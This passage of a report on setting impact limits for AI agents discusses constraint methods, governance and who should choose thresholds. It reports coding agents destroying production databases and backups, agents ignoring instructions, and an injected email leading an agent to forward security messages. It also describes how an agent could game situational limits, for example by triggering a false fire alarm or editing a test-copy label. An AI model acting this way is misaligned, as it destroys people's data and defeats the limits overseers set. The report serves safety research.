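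Raising the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.85 halves the share of airline decisions that pass and changes nothing in retail. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 halves the share of retail decisions that pass and changes nothing for airlines. The changes are abrupt because the decisions receive only a few distinct scores. In another set of runs, all 979 approved plans scored 0.81, 0.855, 0.99 or 1. For those plans, cut-offs of 0.80 and 0.81 were equivalent, but 0.82 would have rejected about one in nine.

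A lower pass rate for the airline isn't necessarily a fault, since its actions may be harder to undo. However, the losses behind the scores can be in different units, such as a share of a fee, a number of audit trail entries or a delay in days, so a score of 0.80 may not represent the same amount of harm in two domains.

The results were less sensitive to the loss weights. Kang and colleagues tried 58 combinations with Qwen3-8B, and none changed the effect on reward by more than 0.053, which was within the margin of error. This shows only that small changes to the chosen weights made little difference, and the original entries could still be wrong.

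These tests give good reason to check what a limit blocks in a new domain before using it there. They don't show that a separate cut-off for each domain would have worked better, because Kang and colleagues didn't measure reward at other cut-offs. How the system responds when an action crosses the cut-off might matter more than where the cut-off is set. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the customer for consent instead of refusing, but they left it out of the comparison because their records of its results conflicted.

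A rise in reward also doesn't show that POLAR prevented harm. Nobody independently checked whether the 1,745 calls it vetoed were harmful. POLAR most often blocked GPT-OSS-120B from processing returns of delivered orders, which it did 150 times. If customers had asked for those returns, the vetoes lowered reward and prevented no harm. An agent can also earn full reward for a task while doing damage that the score doesn't measure.

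Another test makes the gains on airline tasks harder to interpret. Kang and colleagues switched off every relation except exact reversal. No airline tool has an exact reversal, so POLAR blocked almost every change. Yet Qwen3-8B's reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same series of tests. Searching for recovery paths may therefore have raised the reward no more than blocking every change would. A weak agent may score better simply because it makes fewer wrong changes.

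### Limits that depend on the current state

A schedule by domain doesn't change while the agent works, but the right limit may. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give every state s its own limit θ(s). It applies to the expected discounted cost of everything that follows, after any history h that can occur:

V_c(h) ≤ θ(s), where s is the last state in h

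If the limits apply to impact, the impact a robot is expected to cause after entering a crowded room must not exceed that room's limit, no matter how little it has caused so far. An ordinary limit on average impact, checked only at the start, would not ensure this.

In one example, each run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3, where the agent can take an action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The cost limit is 0 in state 1 and 1 in states 2 and 3. A rule based only on the current state would always allow the action in state 3. But the limit in state 1 also applies to all later costs, so the agent may take the action only if it started in state 2.

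An agent that follows this rule needs some memory of where it has been. The agent in the example earns γ/2 on average with memory, but without it can never take the action and earns nothing. Gan and Mandal prove that even approximating the best policy without memory is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is likely to exist for all cases. Approximating the best policy with memory is easier. Their algorithm stores only a target for the reward and cost still to come, which it updates after every step. It comes close to the best possible reward but may exceed each limit by a small amount δ, so a designer who needs the limits to hold exactly should lower them by δ first.

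An agent can still use discounting to make damage count for less by delaying it, as in the calculation of the lowest workable limit. If the agent has moved to another room by the time it does the damage, that room's limit has to prevent it.

A trained agent may also need retraining whenever its limit changes. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to avoid this with a single policy that works for a range of limits, so people can choose the limit when they use the policy. A separate program that rejects actions above a limit can simply switch to a new number.

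### Limits that the agent has to learn

Sometimes nobody knows the right limit in advance. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) gives the examples of a self-driving car in a country with different traffic laws and a new drug whose safe dose isn't yet known. In the paper's model, the limit is "stochastic", and after each action the agent receives a noisy reading of the limit for that state and action. The agent averages the readings from a fixed share of its runs, such as the latest half, so the amount of data grows over time while old readings eventually drop out.

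With probability 1 − δ, every true limit lies within this margin of its estimate:

ζ = min { H, √(4H² · ln(mSAHT/δ) / N) }

Here H is the number of steps in a run, m the number of constraints, S and A the numbers of states and actions, T the number of runs, and N the number of readings for that state and action at that step of the run. With one constraint, 100 states, four actions, 100,000 runs of ten steps and 95% confidence, the margin on a scale from 0 to 10 is about 9.6 after 100 readings and about 1 after 10,000.

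The agent can then use either end of the range. For a limit on impact, the pessimistic estimate is the average minus the margin, and the optimistic estimate is the average plus the margin. Zuo and He's paper reverses the signs because its constraints keep a quantity above a threshold instead of below it.

Suppose the storeroom robot estimates the limit at 5, with a margin of 2. The pessimistic limit of 3 allows only the careful plan, while the optimistic limit of 7 also allows the fast one. If the true limit is 4, a robot using the optimistic limit exceeds it by dragging the boxes out. If the true limit is 6, a robot using the pessimistic limit needlessly gives up 0.2 units of value. Zuo and He also suggest a weighted average of the two limits, which could be any number between 3 and 7.

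The total reward lost and the total violation both provably grow roughly with the square root of the number of runs. A hundred times as many runs would therefore produce about ten times as much total violation, or a tenth as much per run. Pessimistic estimates reduce violations but sacrifice more reward. Even they don't rule out violations during learning, so the method is unsuitable if a single violation could be catastrophic. The proof for pessimistic estimates also assumes that some policy stays strictly below the estimated limits. This can fail early in learning, when subtracting a margin of 9.6 from an estimate of 5 would put the impact limit below zero, and even standing still would violate it.

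The hardest assumption to meet in practice is that the agent receives readings of the limit itself. Observing that a plan had an impact of 5 doesn't tell the agent whether 5 was acceptable. People could rate each outcome, but if they are consistently too lenient, the agent will learn a limit that is too high.

### Manipulated and misread situations

A limit that depends on the situation gives the agent a reason to change the situation. Suppose the limit in the building is 2 units and rises to 10 when the fire alarm goes off. Pressing the alarm has an impact of 1, and breaking the obstacle has an impact of 4. If the rule checks each action against the current limit, the robot can press the alarm and then break the obstacle even when there is no fire.

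Gan and Mandal's rule would forbid this plan, because its total impact is 5, ignoring discounting, and the limit of 2 from before the alarm applies to the whole plan. The rule would still let the robot escape from a real fire. If there is a 1% chance of a fire, planning to break the obstacle in that case adds only 0.04 to the expected impact. However, this depends on a model that correctly predicts what will set off the alarm.

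Safeguards against accidents may not stop an agent that gains from getting around them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) gives the example of a program that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their code. This prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop someone who means to delete the code. A secret password would protect against both. A label that marks a database as a test copy is also little protection if the agent can edit the label.

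An agent can also misread the situation without any incentive to do so. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent had been doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reports the model's later explanation that it had guessed and skipped verification, but a model's account of its own mistake isn't reliable evidence of the cause.

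Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part of the data. A lower limit for production than for testing would not have prevented such a mistake if the agent itself decided which limit applied.

The agent may also lose track of the limit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and identified the model as a cause in 168. In 38 reports, the model ignored instructions. In at least one other case, software had removed the instructions from the model's working context while shortening a long session, so even a better model could not have followed them. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates losing instructions from ignoring them in its experiments by removing restrictions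 from the agent's context while leaving its actual permissions unchanged.

Exceptions, like actions, can also add up to harm even when each is harmless alone. If each exception raises the limit by 20% and the new number becomes the standard, ten exceptions raise it to more than six times the original. Putting an expiry date on each exception would slow this growth. It also matters who has the authority to grant exceptions.

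### An outer limit, trusted information and a strict default

The storeroom's ceiling of 10 units, which no task could raise, can also serve as an outer limit that no situation can raise. No false alarm or mistaken label could then permit the drastic plan, provided the program measures its impact correctly. The outer limit should apply to the agent's total impact across situations, or the agent could use up a separate allowance in each. It also has to be high enough for emergencies, since a limit of 3 would trap the agent in the burning building.

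*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend themselves, applies a similar rule to tools. The software uses the kinds of effect a tool can have to work out how far those effects can be undone. A tool may declare that its effects are harder to undo than this, but if any tool declares that they are easier to undo, the system won't start.

It also helps if the agent doesn't decide which situation it is in. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) use a separate language model to write rules for each task. This model receives the user's request, the tool documentation and information the developer trusts, such as the user's list of email addresses, but not the contents of emails or files. An ordinary program then checks every action against the rules. If the user asks for replies to urgent work emails, the rules might let the agent write to colleagues but not delete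 anything. The rules apply only to that task, so exceptions don't automatically carry over to the next one.

They compared this system with two fixed sets of rules on 20 office tasks.

| Rules | Tasks completed (average) | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, everything except deletion allowed | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, no changes allowed | 0.0 | Yes |
| Written for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

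The last column is based on an email that told the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorize emails. With rules written for each task, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. These are early results from made-up tasks, and they don't show how often the rules would be wrong in real use.

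The language model that writes the rules can still misjudge what the user wants. It also can't plan for instructions it isn't allowed to read, such as when a user asks the agent to do whatever a manager's email says. And because the system checks actions one at a time, it could approve each of a thousand emails that together flood an inbox. *Sapien* (2026) also writes rules from the user's request without showing the rule-writer untrusted content, but its rules can depend on what has happened during the run.

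The check also has to run outside the agent. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) notes that if the rules are only in the agent's prompt, the agent has to enforce them on itself. It proposes checking each flow of information on the network instead, taking into account who is sending what to whom and for which task.

If the situation is unclear, the program can apply the strictest limit that might be right. If such a program had guarded PocketOS's database, it would have held the agent to the production limit until someone confirmed that the data belonged to the test copy. Under this rule, the agent does less whenever information is missing, which gives people a reason to label situations carefully but also to switch the rule off. The strictest limit is also not always the safest. If a smoke detector fails and the agent can't tell whether there is a fire, the strict limit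 keeps it inside even if the building is burning. This default is safe only where the agent can wait without harm until someone finds out more.

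## Who is entitled to set the limit

A strict default helps only if someone has chosen the number and decided who may relax it. Engineers can do part of this work. For the storeroom, they can calculate the lowest workable limit, the impact of the drastic plan and the margin for measurement errors. But 5 units of impact might mean scuffed concrete in a warehouse or scuffed oak in a museum, and engineers can't calculate whether a faster job is worth the damage in either case.

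### Can a measure avoid the moral question?

Early researchers on impact measures tried to keep human values out of the definition, because values are hard to specify and an AI might learn them wrongly. Rohin Shah doubted that a measure built this way could rule out every catastrophe and still leave the AI useful. A measure that reflects what people care about might do both, but somebody would have to find out what that is.

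Shah offered a test case in which people ask an AUP agent to design a robot that cares for the elderly. Shah expected the agent either couldn't do this with low impact or would cause a catastrophe under some version of the task. One reason was that people might learn from the design how to build a dangerous AI.

Victoria Krakovna, lead author on the relative reachability and future tasks papers, largely agreed with Shah in an interview on the podcast AXRP. She described Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not care if the bucket holds ordinary water, but they may care a great deal if it holds some special kind, even though the robot's movement and the splash are the same.

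Krakovna had reservations about the example, but thought designers could build human preferences into an impact measure through how it represents the world or how it weights different options. Suppose a measure tracks ten options with equal weight, and one of them is to use the water in the bucket. A spill then scores 0.1 whatever the bucket holds. If somebody gives that option half the total weight because the water is special, a spill scores 0.5 and exceeds a limit of 0.2. Krakovna was unsure whether learning such weights is any easier than teaching an AI human values in general, but thought it might help to keep impact as a separate part of the reward, where people could inspect it.

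Turner thought Shah's conclusion premature and pointed out that AUP takes no human values as input.

Even if Turner's measure needs no human values, people still have to choose the limit. Turner advises them to stop raising it once the system is useful, but they must still decide how useful is enough and whether a further increase is worth the risk. These are moral choices whenever someone else might bear the damage.

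### Four decisions in one number

A limit of 5 units looks like a single decision, but it combines four:

- whose options count
- how much weight each person's options get
- how much loss to allow
- how to estimate the loss that a plan would cause

Specialists are best placed to make the last of these four decisions. But someone still has to choose how cautious the estimate should be, and a less cautious estimate shifts risk onto whoever suffers if it is wrong. The other three decisions depend on what people owe each other, and expertise in training neural networks gives nobody a special right to make them.

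Existing systems tend to leave several of these decisions to one person. POLAR's curator decides both what counts as undoing an action and how much confidence to put in it. Estimates also depend on who makes them, as the disagreement over Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility classes showed.

### Losses that fall on others

Relative reachability and AUP track what the agent can still do, which may differ from what people can still do. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) instead defines negative side effects by how they affect other agents' ability to act. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

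In one simulation, an agent prepares food in a shared kitchen, and the next cook has a peanut allergy. Ordinary cleaning takes one extra step, and disinfecting takes two. An agent that considers only whether it could cook there again does the ordinary cleaning, so the next cook can't use the kitchen. An agent that considers the next cook's needs disinfects it.

Their method takes the future reward that others can expect, multiplies it by a weight they call a caring coefficient, and adds the result to the agent's own reward. *Be Considerate* (2021), an earlier version by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, shows how this weight changes behaviour when two agents working at the same time both need the only key to a factory. Each agent loses 1 point per step, and the second agent loses another 100 if it never gets the key.

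| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so it will return the key even if it gives the second agent's points very little weight. If it lets the second agent go first, it loses 8 points and saves the other agent 8. The total is the same whichever agent goes first, so someone who cared only about the total would have no reason to prefer either order, and who waits depends only on the weight.

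A limit works in a similar way. The second agent falls 98, 8 or 0 points short of its best result of −25, depending on what the first agent does. Limiting that loss to 10 points would make the first agent return the key, and limiting it to 5 would also make it wait its turn.

An average can hide how much the worst-off person loses. In another simulation, the agent has to put away the key to a mail room that five others may need. Two of them can reach the nearest storage place, four can reach the second, and all five can reach the third, which is far away. The agent chooses the nearest place at a weight of 1, the second at 5 and the third at 25. A rule that lets at most a fifth of people lose access would permit the second place, even though one person could then never collect a package. A rule that protects each person separately would require the third.

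Giving one person more weight can also harm someone else. In a third example, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points each time someone walks through it. The agent crosses the garden if the owner's weight is 0 and goes around if it is 1. If the weight is 10, the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, because keeping the next walker out now counts for 200 points. That walker then has to take the longer path too.

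An owner who wanted the fence could also get it by exaggerating the loss. If the owner reported 200 points instead of 20, the agent would build the fence at a weight of 1, unless the detour were very long. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents may have rewards on very different scales, which they call a classic philosophical problem. Their agents worked in small gridworlds, mostly with exact knowledge of what the others wanted. Outside a simulation, somebody has to supply that knowledge, and that person has a lot of influence over the result.

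### Who has a claim to decide?

Developers know most about how their systems fail. They see problems across many customers and can build in a limit that a careless customer can't remove. But a developer doesn't know which of a customer's databases is the only copy, and a looser limit may make its product more useful and easier to sell. These are reasons to rely on developers for evidence about side effects but let someone else decide how much is acceptable.

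A company that deploys an agent has local knowledge that the developer lacks. It often owns much of what the agent could destroy, which gives it a right to decide and a reason to be careful. Its claim is weaker where its customers or employees would bear the loss. PocketOS, for example, could have chosen to risk its own database, but it couldn't make that choice for the car rental businesses that used its software.

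The user knows what the task is for and can say which changes are welcome, as in research in which a robot asks which features it may change. However, a user who is an employee may have permission to run the agent but no authority to give up the employer's data.

People outside this arrangement have a strong moral claim because they may bear the loss and gain nothing in return. They are also the hardest to ask, since many won't know that the agent exists. If each of them had a veto, the agent could do very little. For example, if a plan slightly affects 100 people and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them agree is only about 13% (0.98^100).

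A public authority can act for people who can't be consulted, and it can limit the combined effect of many agents from different companies. It can also hold every company to the same rule, so that a cautious one doesn't lose business to a reckless one. But it may be slow, companies may lobby it, and it can't assess every storeroom. It is therefore better at setting outer limits and procedures than at deciding how many boxes one robot may move.

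### What users can accept for themselves

One simple way to divide this authority is to let users accept the loss of their own options but not anyone else's. Suppose the storeroom robot can stack the boxes in the user's office or in a shared corridor. If it uses the office, the user loses 5 units and the neighbour loses nothing. If it uses the corridor, the user loses 1 unit and the neighbour loses 6. The table shows the results under a limit of 4 on the weighted total.

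| Weight on the user | Weight on the neighbour | Office | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5, forbidden | 7, forbidden |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5, forbidden | 4, allowed |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5, allowed | 6.5, forbidden |
| 0 | 1 | 0, allowed | 6, forbidden |

The limit and the estimated losses are the same in every row, but changing the weights can reverse the verdict. A user who controls the weights can choose those in the second row and move the inconvenience into the corridor. Under the simple rule, shown in the last row, the user's loss of the use of the office does not count because the user has agreed to it, while the neighbour keeps full protection.

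One user's consent may not be enough to set the limit when the agent could take away options that other people share. For example, a folder may look like the user's own even though a team depends on it. An off-switch is a more serious case. If other people might need to stop the agent, one user's consent can't justify disabling the switch, even if that user owns the machine.

Taken literally, the rule against causing any loss to others is also too strict. It would stop an agent from booking the last table in a restaurant, because nobody else could then have it, yet people do this every day without asking. A more workable rule would let the agent cause roughly the losses that its user could rightfully cause without it. But an agent can make a thousand bookings in the time a person makes one, so customs that work for people may not work for agents. Where they don't, somebody other than the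 user has to decide how much loss the agent may cause other people.

Consent also counts for little if users don't know what they are agreeing to. A user who tells the robot to clear everything out of the storeroom has not agreed to the drastic plan. Before causing a permanent loss, the agent would need to tell the user what would be lost and get an answer about that loss specifically.

### What experts say about setting thresholds

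In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should set thresholds for a model's capabilities, the computing power used to train it, and the probability and severity of harm. The researchers worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford. Their survey did not cover limits on side effects, but someone has to choose the numbers in both cases, so the answers are relevant here.

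The researchers invited 379 people, most of them members of the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), but every question was optional and only 116 people finished. A separate public consultation with open questions drew 45 participants. The table shows the average answers on who should set thresholds.

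| Who should set thresholds | Average |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Participants disagreed more strongly with companies setting thresholds alone than with anything else in the survey. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). They still wanted input from companies (1.12), slightly more than from the people most affected (1.04) and much more than from the general public (0.66). Some warned that the public, including those most affected, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much.

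Support was weaker for turning a threshold into a pass-fail rule. Participants agreed that some level of risk should count as unacceptable (1.25), but their average answer on a strict rule, such as banning the deployment of any system that exceeds a risk threshold, was 0.00. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliable methods of estimating risk. A third of participants were neutral on whether thresholds should be numerical at all, the highest neutral share for any statement, although the average leaned towards yes (0.62).

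Private-sector participants tended to oppose using training compute thresholds to pick out systems for closer examination (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79). Private-sector participants were also less keen for a company to notify an independent public body if its model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33).

The results are better evidence of what this group rejected than of what would work. A panel could itself be slow or dominated by its best-funded members, and the survey doesn't cover how the panel should reach a decision. The researchers also point out that asking about thresholds in such detail may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

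### A limit on accidental deaths at sea

The United States has used a numerical limit on unintended harm since 1994. Fishing boats that are after other species sometimes kill dolphins, seals and whales, and ships, nets and sonar add to the toll. NOAA Fisheries' *Potential Biological Removal Levels* describes how the government calculates the number of animals that people can remove from a population each year, on top of natural deaths, while it stays at a healthy size or recovers to one:

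limit = minimum population × half the maximum growth rate × recovery factor

Suppose a population could grow by at most 4% a year when small, and scientists are confident that it has at least 1,000 animals. Half of that growth rate is 2%, or 0.02. With a recovery factor of 0.5, the limit is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 animals a year.

Each part leaves room for error. Scientists use the low end of their population estimate, so if they could be sure of only 600 animals, the limit would fall to 6. Poor data therefore leads to a stricter limit, which gives anyone who wants a higher one a reason to support better counts. Using only half the growth rate leaves the rest for recovery. The recovery factor can reduce the limit further, to as few as 2 animals in the example.

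Different people make the different decisions:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| The goal, the formula and a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1 | Congress |
| Guidelines and default values within that range | The agency |
| Estimates of population size, growth and deaths | Scientists |
| What happens when deaths exceed the limit | Congress sets the framework, and the agency draws up plans |

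Congress could therefore decide whether dolphins were worth protecting and leave the counting to scientists. Fact and judgement aren't completely separate, though. Taylor, Scott and colleagues report that the agency's guidelines set a default recovery factor of 0.1 for endangered species, which is partly a decision about how much risk to take with them. Wade (1994), in *Managing populations under the Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1994*, proposed using computer simulations to choose both the recovery factor and the minimum population estimate. Simulations can show which values meet a target, but someone has to choose the target. According to *Application of potential biological removal methods to seabird populations*, a depleted population whose losses stay below the limit should eventually have a 95% chance of exceeding half of what its habitat can support, though a legislature could reasonably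 have chosen 90% or 99%.

The limit also lets the agency act before the damage is obvious. Under the earlier approach, officials waited for evidence that a population was declining. In the eastern tropical Pacific, experts needed 17 years to collect enough data to show that tuna fishing had depleted the dolphins.

Another strength is that the limit applies to the whole population rather than to each boat. If 20 boats each kill one animal a year, each may look careful, but together they kill twice the limit of 10. The same can happen with AI agents, and only someone who can see and control them all can prevent it.

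Exceeding the limit doesn't automatically stop all fishing. The agency classifies fisheries by how much they contribute to the deaths and, for the populations of greatest concern, draws up plans to reduce those deaths. Exceeding this kind of limit prompts people to act, whereas in this report's storeroom example, a plan that exceeds a limit is rejected before it runs.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Lost options, unlike dead animals, have no natural unit that everybody can count. Animals also reproduce, which is why the formula can allow some deaths every year. Nothing similar replaces a leaked password or a record deleted without a backup, so the growth rate is zero and the formula gives a limit of zero. It therefore can't be used to decide how many permanent losses to allow.

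The formula also treats the animals in a population as interchangeable, which doesn't work for people, because a small average loss doesn't help the one person who can never reach the mail room key. Finally, a dolphin population changes slowly enough for periodic surveys, but a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight.

The division of work carries over to AI systems. A legislature could set the goal and decide whose losses count, an agency could choose cautious values within a legal range, and specialists could estimate the losses. They could do all of this before anyone knows which company's agent will exceed the limit.

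### The position in late 2026

AI governance hasn't reached that point. In the European Union, the main document on risks from the most advanced models is a code of practice that supplements the AI Act. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter describe the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the law.

Under the code, the companies that provide the models decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they must define their criteria in advance, so that they can't loosen them just before a release. They are supposed to release a model only once all its systemic risks are at acceptable levels. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this as a form of pre-commitment and notes that companies must also publish summaries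 of their safety frameworks. Publishing the summaries makes the criteria easier to criticize, but the companies still choose them, despite the conflict of interest that worried the experts in the survey.

The criteria also concern a different kind of risk. Companies must define their risk tiers by a model's capabilities, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that its safety chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk and not to AI systems. An agent with access to a company's files is a system built around a model. A tier that describes how well the model can find security flaws doesn't limit how many of those files the agent may delete.

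Lawmakers can set numerical thresholds when the quantity is easy to measure. As Schuett and colleagues note, the AI Act uses 10²⁵ training operations to identify models with systemic risk. But that threshold triggers extra obligations and doesn't cap any harm.

The United States relies on voluntary commitments. In August 2026, the government and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the rulebook is not public, which would prevent people from objecting to any limits in it, whoever set them.

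On 29 September, six companies signed a further agreement with President Trump. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a four-point plan within a self-regulatory framework. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the four points as internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, and adds that federal legislation could follow. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that in December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

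An auditor can check whether a company keeps to its limits, but that is different from deciding what the limits should be. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) argues that self-regulation can be effective, but safety and public trust also require collaboration with the government and others with a stake in the outcome. The new control standards might eventually include numerical limits for agents, though the commitments reported so far concern procedures.

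Neither the EU code nor the White House commitments, as published or reported, set a numerical limit on the side effects of AI agents. An industry regulator may have set one for a particular use. Otherwise, developers and the companies that deploy their agents choose the limit, and people outside those companies may not learn what it is until an agent has deleted something they needed.
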